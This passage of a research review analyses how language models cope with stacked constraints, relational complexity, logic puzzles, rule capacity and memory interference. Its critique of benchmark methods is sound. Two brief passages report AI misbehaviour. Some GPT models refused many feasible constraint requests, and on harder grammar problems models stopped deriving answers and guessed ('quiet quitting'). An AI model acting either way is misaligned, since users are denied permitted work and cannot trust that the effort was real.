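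Vasileva separately tested 444 requests whose constraints could not all be met, and in these one rule clearly displaced another. When a request banned a letter but also required a word containing it, models included the word at least 73% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time.

Another weakness is that each correlation rests on few answers. If the program drew rules evenly, a given pair would appear in fewer than 1% of the four-rule requests and about 10% of the twelve-rule ones. An average over hundreds of pairs can still be informative, but the correlation for any one pair is rough.

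Xu and colleagues report a flat success rate per rule, as multiplication predicts. As they went from one to three format rules, the share of individual rules met stayed between 33% and 40%, while the share of tasks with every rule met fell from 33.4% to 12.5%. But they had kept a task only if a strong model met all its rules in at least one of eight attempts. A three-rule task is more likely to fail that test if one rule is hard, so the remaining three-rule tasks probably contain easier rules, which could hide a decline in the per-rule rate. Three rules may also be too few to show a decline, since several of the models Vasileva tested did slightly better with two or three rules than with one. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from 78.9% to 84.8%.

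### Why pooled rates can't be multiplied

Vasileva describes the chance of meeting all the rules as approximately the product of the rates for meeting each one. The pooled figures don't fit this, because eight rules that are each met 40.7% of the time would all be met less than 0.1% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%.

Much of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. With eight rules, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, nearly all of it from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. The rest must come from rules that are met or broken together within a single model's answers. Some sets of rules are easier to follow than others, and a refusal breaks most of the rules at once.

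Even a correlation of 0.067 matters considerably across eight rules. Suppose each answer has its own success rate, and these rates vary around 40% just enough to give every pair of rules that correlation (a beta-binomial model). All eight rules then hold in 0.44% of answers, nearly seven times the 0.07% expected if the rules were independent.

An average rate alone says little about joint success unless it is very high. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), a study of how well models keep track of which items belong together, sets out bounds that hold however the failures are related. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) puts the chance of getting all m items right at no less than

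1 − m × (1 − average rate),

or zero if that is negative, and no more than the rate for the hardest item. Applied to eight rules with an average of 40.7%, these bounds allow anything from zero to 40.7%. With an average of 99%, all eight rules must hold at least 92% of the time.

Vasileva compares models' actual success with a prediction that assumes rules fail independently, and finds that models beat the prediction by 26 points with one rule and by about one point with twelve. A single rule has no other rules to interact with, so interaction can't explain the 26-point gap. The gap appears because the prediction uses each rule's average success across all numbers of rules tested, which is lower than its success alone. Most of the apparent benefit of combining a few rules is therefore an artefact of how the prediction is calculated.

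Vasileva's title calls the collapse a phase transition. In physics and mathematics, that usually means an abrupt change at a critical point, as when water freezes. The curve fitted to the all-satisfied rate has no such point:

P(k) = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003.

Apart from the tiny constant, each added rule multiplies the success rate by about 0.69, whether it is the second or the ninth. The number of rules at which the rate falls below 50% is only a convenient marker.

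This curve looks like one from models that follow each rule 69% of the time at any load, even though the per-constraint rate fell to 41% with eight rules. The falling rate lowered joint success about as much as the clustering of failures raised it. The curve's smoothness also comes partly from averaging. According to Vasileva's fit to the first eight loads, GPT-5.5 lost about 2.7% of its per-constraint rate with each added rule. At that pace, its rate would have fallen from 98% with one rule to 73% with twelve, but it fell to 53%.

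How much failures cluster depends heavily on the task. In an earlier version of the study, for the machine-learning conference ICML, Vasileva found an average correlation of only 0.017 in text but 0.89 when models had to pick out objects in an image that met several conditions. A model that misreads the image gets most of the conditions wrong together. Purpura and colleagues found a high correlation in text too, 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1 between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. An AI judge scored both, so a single impression of the text may have determined both scores.

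### Failures that have nothing to do with the rules

Part of the fall in the per-constraint rate comes from the test's limit on output length. Most models could produce at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384, and this alone moved it from tenth place to second. In a later experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 73% of its per-constraint rate with each added rule under the original limit and 88% under a higher one. With the higher limit, the point at which it met every rule less than half the time moved from three rules to five.

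Models also had to put their answer between two tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of cases. When the tags were missing, the program scored everything the model had written, including any reasoning. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible requests were refusals. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures to avoid a letter, 443 were refusals whose explanation contained the forbidden letter.

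The checking programs also made some rules appear to interfere. An audit found that they sometimes counted code, tables or bullet points as sentences, so an answer with a correct table could wrongly fail a rule about sentence length. Vasileva fixed the main errors of this kind before the final analysis. Truncated answers and refusals remain in the results, and both could become more common as rules are added, even if no rule makes another harder to follow.

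### Measuring soft conflicts

Elder and colleagues say two instructions are in soft conflict when it is possible but hard to follow both, such as an instruction to write at least 300 words and another to never repeat a word. They wrote ten instructions for each of 538 queries, using a program to avoid outright contradictions, and made shorter lists by removing instructions at random. The best of their five models, Llama-3.3-70B, followed 88% of instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten.

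To measure conflict, they took each list apart:

1. They gave the model the same query with only two of the instructions, and repeated this for every pair on the list.
2. For each pair, they recorded how often the model broke at least one of the two instructions.
3. They added up these results, counting each pair once in each direction, and divided by the number of instructions on the list.

The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. Elder and colleagues infer that longer lists contain more inherent conflict, and that this partly explains why compliance falls. They add that the score can't be a side effect of long lists, because the model never saw more than two instructions at a time.

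The formula produces most of this rise by itself. A list of n instructions has n × (n − 1) ordered pairs, so dividing by n leaves a factor of n − 1. The score would go up ninefold between two instructions and ten even if every pair were equally difficult. Elder and colleagues don't correct for this, but dividing their published averages by n − 1 does:

| Number of instructions | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
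|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by n − 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The corrected score stays the same as the list gets longer. A typical pair of constraints from a list of ten is no harder than a pair from a list of two, which is expected when the shorter lists are drawn at random from the longer ones.

Even the flat value of about 0.23 doesn't show conflict, because the score counts any failure within a pair. At Llama's success rate of 88% per instruction, a model would break at least one of two unrelated instructions in 1 − 0.88² = 23% of answers, which is almost exactly the average score. Particular pairs may still conflict.

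Elder and colleagues also report that lists with higher scores had lower compliance. The correlation was −0.79 with two instructions and weakened to −0.37 with ten. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed with two instructions, because the score and the compliance rate both measure how often the model fails the same pair. Elder and colleagues suggest that the correlation weakens because some conflicts may involve three or more instructions, such as limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence. They add that models may also just struggle with longer lists.

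Their underlying idea remains plausible, because each instruction on a longer list could conflict with more of the others. Testing it requires a measure that separates failures caused by conflict from ordinary failures.

### One JSON rule and nine broken ones

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) uses a measure of this kind. It takes the rate at which a model follows two instructions together and subtracts the product of its success rates on each one alone. A negative difference means that the model does worse on the pair than it would if the two instructions were unrelated. Because the separate success rates come from requests with only one instruction, this measure catches interference that Vasileva's correlations can miss.

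They tested all 231 pairs from a pool of 22 program-checked instructions on three models. Fifteen pairs were impossible to follow together. Nine of these involved the JSON rule, since a valid JSON file can't, for example, begin with "Answer:" or contain section headings. Of the other 216 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse than expected on 26, or about 12%. It always followed the instructions to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section listing at least two assumptions when they were given separately. It never followed both when they were given together, perhaps because it also wrote the assumptions as bullet points.

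Some instructions helped each other. Sonnet did better than expected on 42 pairs and worse than expected on 41, even with the impossible pairs included. Asking for named sources combined particularly well with other rules. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a required section gives the citations a natural place.

The exact share of conflicting pairs is uncertain. Anand and Chattaraj give a 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, which doesn't contain their own estimate of about 12%, and they acknowledge that the count depends on the rule for statistical significance. They put more weight on finding a similar pattern across models, but the correlations between models were only 0.23 to 0.28. Those correlations also include the impossible pairs, which fail for every model and so make the patterns look more alike.

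In their main experiment, they drew up to 20 instructions at random without removing impossible combinations. The models followed about 96% of instructions when given one. When given twenty, Sonnet followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Impossible pairs must account for some of this drop, and how much depends on which rules the model breaks. Given all 22 instructions, a model could break four (JSON, all lowercase, the code block and the 50-word limit), and the other 18 would contain no impossible pairs. A model that produced JSON would have to break nine other instructions and one of two incompatible length limits, so it could follow at most 12. In one answer with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and broke four other rules as a result.

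Pairwise conflict doesn't explain the differences between models, however. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs, 36 compared with 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini, but declined the most. Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to accumulation. This must mean that a long list makes each instruction harder to follow even when no particular pair is the cause, because the 20% is a per-constraint rate, which multiplication leaves unchanged. The task also matters, since GPT-5-mini followed 44% of twenty instructions from the same pool when the models wrote code, about the same as Sonnet.

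### Adding rules that the answer already meets

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) added constraints without adding conflict. They took problems that a model had solved and extracted five constraints from each correct answer, covering method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with those constraints attached. The original answer would still have been correct and would have met every constraint. In a manual check of 200 constraints, 97.5% matched the answer they came from.

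Models nevertheless failed some problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 91% of its successes on average across mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94% in mathematics but only 51% in programming.

Some of this loss would occur without any constraints, because a model that solves a problem once may fail it the next time. Qi and colleagues tested six models on math problems reworded to be as long as the versions with constraints. The models still solved 93% to 98% of the problems they had solved before, 3 to 8 points more than with the constraints. That difference is a better estimate of the interference than the total loss. It is modest, but a conflict between the constraints can't explain it, because the model had already written an answer that met them all. This comparison measures success on the problem, so it doesn't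 show whether the constraints also make one another harder to follow.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A similar method could test that directly. An experimenter would choose a target rule, such as writing exactly 50 words, and start from an answer that meets it and many other rules, so that any list drawn from those rules can be satisfied. The experimenter would then measure how often the model follows the target rule when it is the only rule given, and when one, three, seven or eleven others are added.

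The added rules would be either neutral or competing, depending on whether they affect length. A neutral rule might ban a word that doesn't suit the topic anyway, while a competing rule might require a fixed number of sentences, each longer than the last. Prompts would need to be equally long in both conditions, and the model would need enough room to finish its answer. The experimenter would count refusals separately and repeat each request many times with the same model to avoid the problems of pooling.

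| Explanation | Success on the target rule | Success on all the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only multiply | Stays the same whatever the experimenter adds | Equals the product of the rates measured alone |
| Particular rules interfere | Falls with competing rules but not neutral ones | Results from pairs predict results from longer lists |
| A long list makes every rule harder | Falls with neutral rules too, as their number grows | Falls below what the pairs predict |

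More than one of these explanations could be true for the same model. An experimenter could estimate the effect of each competing rule from lists of two rules, add those effects to predict success with twelve, and attribute any further drop to the list's length or to conflicts among three or more rules. Repeating the test with only neutral rules would help separate these two causes.

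## What happens when the constraints must be solved jointly?

Some problems can't be solved one rule at a time. Examples include the five rising sentence lengths and logic puzzles whose clues help only in combination. Researchers have built several benchmarks from such problems, and one bases its measure of difficulty on Halford's theory of relational complexity.

### Matrices, DNA and molecules

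*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) presents REL, a set of problems in algebra, biology and chemistry. The paper defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent sources of variation that a solver must represent at the same time to carry out a reasoning step. This is separate from the difficulty of working out the value of each source.

The algebra problems are numerical versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern. One matrix has the rows 723, 38, 761 and 152, 204, 356, followed by 233, 279 and a blank. The model has to fill the blank from eight options without being told the rule. In the complete rows, the last number is the sum of the other two, so the answer is 512. In other matrices of this type, some columns have a hidden minus sign, and the model has to find signs that fit every complete row.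 REL gives a matrix with n columns a complexity of n.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 on rules of different complexity, using matrices with the same number of entries so that size couldn't explain differences in accuracy. When each number was the previous one plus a fixed amount (complexity 2 in REL), accuracy was still about 91% on matrices with 30 rows and 30 columns. When every row contained the same 30 numbers in a different order (complexity 30), Claude and Gemini fell to about 12%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by nearly 40%. Row sums were harder still. With nine columns, GPT-5.2 got 21% right and the others were near chance.

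In the main biology task, the model reads DNA sequences and a family tree, usually of 50 organisms. It has to name every member of a group of distant relatives that share a stretch of DNA they didn't inherit from a recent common ancestor. Average accuracy fell from 35% for groups of 4 to 1% for groups of 25, even though the tree stayed the same size. Group size explained more of the variation in accuracy than sequence length, prompt length or any other factor the researchers measured.

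In chemistry, the models scored 65.7% when judging whether all the molecules in a list had the same formula and 38.1% when finding the largest fragment they shared. REL rates both tasks 2, because a solver can compare each new molecule with a running result. Lengthening the list from 5 molecules to 50 raised accuracy on the first task from 56% to 71% and made little difference to the second until the list reached 50. In a third task, the models were shown some of the molecules that share a formula and found only 26.0% of the missing ones. The three scores aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a yes-or-no question and the last is the share of a long list that the models recovered.

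### Does REL count what Halford counted?

Halford and colleagues scored a task by its most demanding step alone. REL's definition is similar, but many of its scores count everything the answer depends on. Someone adding a list of eight numbers can keep a running total, so each step involves only three numbers, however long the list is.

The shuffled rows are just as easy to segment. To find the missing number, a solver can take each number from a complete row and look for it in the incomplete one. Claude's failures suggest that it had trouble before that stage. It often cycled through several possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it usually chose correctly and then almost always found the number.

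When the signs are hidden, a solver can't just add up each row, because it has to find signs that fit all the complete rows together. A matrix with nine columns has eight unknown signs, which allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The solver can test these one by one or treat the rows as equations. The difficulty therefore grows with the number of combinations as well as with the length of the sum. GPT-5.2 could have scored its 21% without finding the signs. Changing a sign never changes whether a total is odd or even, so a solver can rule out about half of a random set of wrong options without knowing any signs. Guessing among the rest would be right about 25% of the time.

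The biology scores have a different weakness, because an answer counts as correct only if it names the whole group. Scores therefore fall as groups grow, even if the model is equally good at finding each member. If a model finds each member independently and gets groups of four right 35% of the time, it has about a 77% chance of finding any one member. It would then name all 25 members of a larger group 0.1% of the time. The fall to 1% is no steeper than that, so it doesn't require a limit on how many organisms the model can consider together. A solver that has found the shared DNA can also check the organisms one at a time.

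Three of REL's tasks resist simple segmentation better:

- Supplying the missing molecules requires a systematic way to generate every structure with the same formula. Once the solver has that, it can cross off the ones already on the list.
- Another chemistry task asks for one fragment from each of several molecules, so that the fragments contain a given total number of alcohol groups, for example. As with the sentence lengths, the right choice for one depends on the others. But the researchers' own program finds possible totals by dynamic programming, which goes through the molecules in order and records every total it could have reached so far.
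- A second biology task asks how mutations in a protein affect one another. The model sees the protein's measured fitness with every combination of mutations and chooses the best explanation.

The mutation task is the closest to the bar graphs that Halford and colleagues used in 2005, because both require the solver to judge whether the effect of one variable depends on others. In one problem, the original protein has a fitness of 2.40. One mutation lowers it by 0.65 and another by 1.15, so if they act independently, the two together should bring it to 0.60. The measured value is 0.57, which is close enough to count the mutations as independent.

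With two mutations, GPT-5.2 chose the right explanation 77% to 83% of the time, depending on the protein. It scored 16% to 35% with three mutations, 40% to 47% with four, and 7% to 12% with six. Guessing would have scored about 25% on the problems with three or more mutations, so the lowest scores suggest a consistent mistake, such as preferring one kind of explanation. Table size could explain part of the drop here too, because the table grows from 4 rows to 64 and REL has no equivalent of Halford's matched problems. A solver who knows the formula for an interaction can also calculate it by adding and subtracting one value at a time.

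REL is therefore good evidence that models struggle to find and apply rules that depend on many values, but much weaker evidence of a limit on how many variables they can relate in one step.

### More reasoning, examples and tools

Extra reasoning helped only slightly. Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 lifted GPT-5.2 from 15.2% to 17.6% on nine-column row sums and Claude from 15.2% to 16.8%. In chemistry, the average change was 0.4%. With lists of fewer than 20 molecules, one worked example added between 3.4 and 6.6 points on the three main tasks, but the tasks' order of difficulty stayed the same.

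The researchers also told a model to solve the DNA task in four steps, starting with the shared sequences and then checking the tree. Accuracy rose from 45% to 65% for groups of 4 and from 15% to 25% for groups of 10, but stayed at 5% for groups of 25. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* attributes this to the difficulty of keeping track of many bindings at once, though compounding errors could have the same effect. The test was probably small, since every published score is a multiple of five.

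GPT-5.4 found only about 9% of the missing molecules when it could use RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, which was no better than it did without the toolkit. RDKit can read and compare molecules, but the researchers had used a different program, Surge, to generate the full sets, so the result doesn't show that outside programs are useless for joint problems.

### Applying a whole grammar to one string

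*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. Some rules replace a symbol with two others, and the rest replace a symbol with a piece of the final string. The answer is yes if some sequence of rules leads from the starting symbol to exactly that string. Several rules may fit any one piece, but the rules chosen for all the pieces have to form a single structure.

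GPT-4.1 mini solved a five-symbol example correctly. It listed the places where the string could divide in two, then found that one part of the grammar could produce the first four symbols and another part the fifth. Standard algorithms solve such problems step by step, but the work grows with the number of rules and the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as many steps.

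Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested eight models in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, while three small open-weight models were at chance. Accuracy dropped sharply at string lengths between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model was near chance on the largest grammars.

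The models also did less work on the harder problems. The number of tokens they wrote peaked early, at about 10% of the allowed maximum, and then fell as strings got longer. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. As strings got longer, these models moved from deriving the string to guessing from features such as its length. One answer correctly rejected a string, but because it lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

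Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". For o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, they infer it from the drop in tokens. The drop resembles o4-mini's behaviour in the keyword test, where it spent far less time on 500 keywords than on 250. If a model stops applying the procedure with most of its allowance left, we can't tell how many rules it could have combined. Two small Gemma 3 models didn't improve when the researchers trained them on grammars, strings and correct answers, but that training didn't cover how to derive a string.

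### Logic puzzles that get larger

Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house, has been used to test language models for longer. *Faith and Fate* (2023) used it alongside multiplication and a dynamic programming problem, and derived how errors accumulate as a problem requires more parallel or successive operations. For *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 versions of Einstein's puzzle, each with two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as names, drinks and hobbies.

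In a puzzle with three houses in a row, one clue is that the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. Another is that the milk drinker doesn't live in the second house. Neither clue alone determines where the milk drinker lives, but together they leave only the third house, because there is no house to the left of the first one.

A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements before the solver uses any clues. That is 1,296 for three houses and four attributes, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six of each. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that models solved completely, by number of arrangements.

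| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (best of three runs) | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

A puzzle with many possible arrangements isn't always hard, because a few clues may eliminate nearly all of them. Lin and colleagues also ran each puzzle through Z3, a conventional solving program, and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. Puzzles with no contradictions usually need only a chain of simple deductions. On puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, o1-preview used about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per contradiction. Above 30 contradictions, the length of its reasoning no longer grew in proportion.

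Models often failed puzzles they could sometimes solve. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles in one attempt, but at least one of 128 attempts was right for 69.1% of them. A majority vote among those attempts solved only 37.6%, and asking GPT-4o to check and correct its own answer solved 33.0%, even though checking a completed grid against the clues is much easier than finding it and can be done one clue at a time.

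### Hard problems and weak solvers

Lin and colleagues point out that puzzles of this kind are NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but with every known method, the work of finding one grows explosively with the size of the puzzle in the worst case. This difficulty is a property of the problem, so it applies to people, models and conventional programs alike. But Z3 can solve a puzzle with six houses, so failure on a puzzle that size comes from the limits of the person or model attempting it.

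The steep drop in accuracy that Lin and colleagues called a "curse of complexity" was largely a weakness of the models they tested. LLM Stats, which collects benchmark scores, lists two newer models, Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking and Qwen3 235B Instruct, at 97.3% and 95.0% on *ZebraLogic*, compared with 81.0% for o1.

Another way to separate the two is to have a program solve the constraints jointly. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, had models translate each clue into a formal instruction and passed the result to an exact solver. If the solver found no solution, or more than one, the model revised its translation. On puzzles with between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ arrangements, a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 6.5% alone and 83% with the solver. On the next larger size of puzzle, it solved 0% alone and 51.5% with the solver.

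The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the models had only 4,096 tokens per response. Without the solver, a version of the same model trained to reason at length did worse than the others, probably because it ran out of tokens. Some failures remain even with the solver. The model still has to translate the clues, mostly one by one, and a single mistranslation can spoil the answer. The solver turns a joint problem into something closer to a list of independent rules, where even a small error rate per rule makes at least one error more likely as the list grows.

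Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, found a similar gap between how hard the problems were and how well the models solved them. They asked 12 models to trace what simple abstract machines do, such as one that marks off matching letters to test whether "abba" reads the same backwards. Ordinary programs solved the tasks in under a millisecond, but the best model, o3, got every part of the answer right in 27.8% of tasks. In failed answers, an AI judge generally rated the models higher for understanding the terms than for applying the machine's rules. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 39.1% when a perfect checker could choose from 32 attempts. Dong and colleagues saw no ceiling on performance and describe the obstacle as one of efficiency.

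Some solver weaknesses have little to do with joint reasoning. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), adding five irrelevant clues to four-by-five puzzles cut the share that o3-mini solved by about 15 percentage points. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and two other models on family trees and networks, and attributed their failures on larger problems mainly to token limits and incomplete answers.

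### People and models on the same task

A direct comparison of people and models exists, but it covers a narrow range. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave people and five models the relationships among six people and asked questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Amber?" They had to name the person in some versions and write the question as a formula, friend(parent(amber)), in others. Arbitrary symbols replaced the names and relationships in half the questions.

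On questions with two relationships, like the one about Amber, the 32 people in the final sample scored 77% across all versions, and the models scored 93%. People were better at naming the person (82.8%) than writing the formula (71.1%). Across questions of all lengths, the models were better at writing the formula (95.0%) than naming the person (79.8%).

Only the models answered longer questions, and their accuracy fell from 93.0% with two relationships to 82.4% with five. Multiplying a fixed success rate for each relationship predicts almost the same decline. An accuracy of 93.0% with two relationships implies a rate of about 96.4% for each, which predicts 89.7%, 86.5% and 83.4% for three, four and five. The models scored 88.2%, 86.0% and 82.4%. These scores are averages over different models and versions, so the match doesn't prove that the steps fail independently, but the decline can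 be explained without a limit on joint processing.

The task also lets people and models work serially. They can find Amber's parent, then forget Amber and find that person's friend. Evelo and colleagues therefore measure how reliably people and models follow a chain, rather than how well they consider several variables together. Halford's bar graphs would make a better shared test because the problems are matched. REL's mutation task is similar, but its problems aren't matched and it has no human scores.

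## Do language models have a fixed capacity for rules?

If a language model can follow only so many rules at once, it should reach that limit even when each rule is very easy and unrelated to the others. Few tests use such rules. Asking for a report that includes required keywords also tests writing, and rules about length or format interfere with one another. Hennadii Kutomanov designed the test in *Instruction Capacity* to avoid both problems, and used it to express a model's capacity as a number of rules with a margin of error.

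### Replacing words in meaningless text

Under each rule, the model must replace every instance of one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", in a random sequence of short nouns. No replacement word appears in the original sequence or triggers another rule, so applying one rule never changes what another requires. A program checks every word that the model should have replaced.

Kutomanov gave 2,958 of these tasks to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They had between 1 and 256 rules and between 20 and 10,240 words of text, with 642,430 words to replace in all. Kutomanov then estimated what affects the log odds of a correct replacement, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of getting it right:

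- Each doubling of the number of rules lowers the log odds by about 0.43, all the way from 1 rule to 128.
- A rule's place in the list makes almost no difference for the first eight rules, but the 65th to 128th rules score about 1.05 lower than the first.
- After the early part of the answer, the log odds fall by about 2.67 each time the word's position doubles.
- Replacing every word in the text instead of only a few lowers the log odds by about 9.35.

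How much replacing the text required mattered more than the number of rules. With eight rules and a text made from eight different words, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and a longer text made from 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right.

Kutomanov combined these effects into estimates of capacity:

| Share of the text to replace | Capacity at 95% correct | Capacity at 50% correct |
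|---|---|---|
| Very little | 37–38 rules | 44–46 rules |
| Every word | 18–19 rules | about 30 rules |

The model's limit is graded. Rule-following starts to get worse with the second rule, and capacity changes with the threshold and halves when the text is denser. If the model had 37 slots for rules, any list of up to 37 would fit and the choice of threshold would hardly matter.

A gradual decline can look like a sudden limit in a chart of percentages, because the same drop in log-odds barely changes accuracy when accuracy is near 100%. Suppose a model makes a replacement correctly 99.9% of the time with one rule, and each doubling of the number of rules lowers its log-odds of success by 0.43. Going from 1 rule to 128 takes seven doublings, which would lower its accuracy only to 98.0%. If it started at 95%, the same seven doublings would lower its accuracy to 48%.

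This may explain some of the thresholds that Jaroslawicz and colleagues saw in their keyword test. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to hold steady and then drop, but its log odds fell by between 0.9 and 1.8 with each doubling from 50 keywords to 500. OpenAI's o3 is harder to explain this way, because its log odds fell by only 0.2 between 100 and 250 keywords, then by 3.3 between 250 and 500.

### What the 37 rules mean

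Kutomanov calculates the figure of 37 or 38 rules by adding up estimated reductions in the log odds of a correct replacement. As Kutomanov acknowledges, this is not the number of rules at which GPT-4o mini's accuracy drops to 95%. Under the easiest conditions, the estimated log odds are 18.81. An average of 95% correct requires 4.97, allowing for some tasks being harder than others, so the difference is 13.84. Each new rule adds one reduction for lengthening the list and another for its own place in it. The capacity is the number of rules at which the total reduction reaches 13.84. By the 37th rule, the length of the list accounts for about 2.2 of the total and the places of all the rules for about 11.

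But a single replacement depends on the position of only one rule. The fitted formula gives a penalty of about 0.5 for the 37th position. Under the easiest conditions, the formulas therefore predict that the model would apply even the last of 37 rules almost perfectly. The capacity is better understood as an index for comparing models than as a prediction of their accuracy.

The easiest conditions also can't all occur together, because they require both a short text and very few words to replace. A text with 37 rules in which one different word in 16 needs replacing must contain at least 592 words, but length begins to reduce accuracy at about 274. The capacities in the table apply only to the beginning of the answer to a short text. When the model must replace every word, the table gives a capacity of about 30 rules at 50% correct, but GPT-4o mini was already at about 50% with eight rules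 in the example with eight different words.

Some of the failures had little to do with remembering rules. In 995 of the 2,958 tasks, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text by skipping lines, merging them or stopping early. The program counted every later replacement as wrong, including those the model might have made correctly if it had kept its place. The model was more likely to lose its place when texts were longer or replacements were denser, but the number of rules made no difference once Kutomanov accounted for those two factors.

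These results come from one small model, GPT-4o mini, which is more than two years old. Kutomanov doesn't assume that other models follow the same pattern, and estimates that measuring a leading model of October 2026 the same way would cost about $9,500, compared with $6 for GPT-4o mini.

### Remembering which value belongs to which name

Following a replacement rule requires the model to keep track of pairs of words. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* tests that ability alone. The model reads a list that pairs each name with a one-word task, and then has to give the task for one of the names. The main measure is the number of pairs at which recall falls to halfway between the model's score with one pair and chance.

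Among 29 open-weight models that could reliably do the test with one pair, the halfway point ranged from 3 pairs to at least 24, the most this version of the test allowed. Larger models didn't always have a higher halfway point. In the Pythia family, it stayed between 3 and 6 even though the largest model had 29 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 to at least 24 as models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but was 16 for the model with 7 billion.

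The researchers measured recall in 12 smaller models at many list lengths and found that it declined gradually. They point out that the choice of threshold could therefore change which model looks better. For example, one model might have a halfway point of 20 pairs and a gentle decline, and another a halfway point of 15 and a steep decline. With slopes in the range they measured, the first might keep 90% of its original performance only up to 2 pairs, and the second up to 4. The second model would then suit a buyer who needed high reliability, despite its lower "capacity".

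A recall test also can't show why a model failed. The model may no longer have the value in any usable form, or it may still have the value but fail to retrieve it. Only the first kind of failure would indicate a limit on storage.

### When old values get in the way

Information can be hard to retrieve when it resembles other information. In what psychologists call proactive interference, something learned earlier disrupts memory for something learned later, as when an old phone number comes to mind instead of the new one. A language model faces the same risk when a user changes a word limit from 50 to 80 and then to 60, because it may follow one of the earlier limits.

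Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 labels, such as "landform: valley" followed later by "landform: dune". The model had to report the last value of each label. As the number of values per label rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. There are about seven doublings between 3 and 400, so a model that lost ten points with each would go from 100% to 30%.

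Most mistakes were outdated values for the right label. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, they gave much older values, and at the highest loads they increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

The length of the text can't explain the whole decline. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only how many of the 46 labels the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two labels but less than 5% of the time with all 46. But reporting more labels also made the answer longer, which may have caused some of the errors.

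They also compared 30 open-weight models by size and by context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. Larger models resisted interference better (p = 0.005), but the context window had no detectable effect (p = 0.886). This is good evidence that models don't fail because they run out of room for the text. However, size and context window together explained only 26% of the differences between models, and the analysis left out models that reason at length before answering. The tests ended in May 2025.

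Wang and Sun conclude that models have a single limited capacity to resist interference, similar to human working memory. But their results show that this capacity depends on how a user arranges the input, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. When they gave the updates in random order, accuracy declined gradually. In the same kind of test with the updates in a strict sequence, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain load and then dropped abruptly to nearly zero, as a fixed capacity predicts. Each model had its own threshold, which was higher for larger models in the same family.

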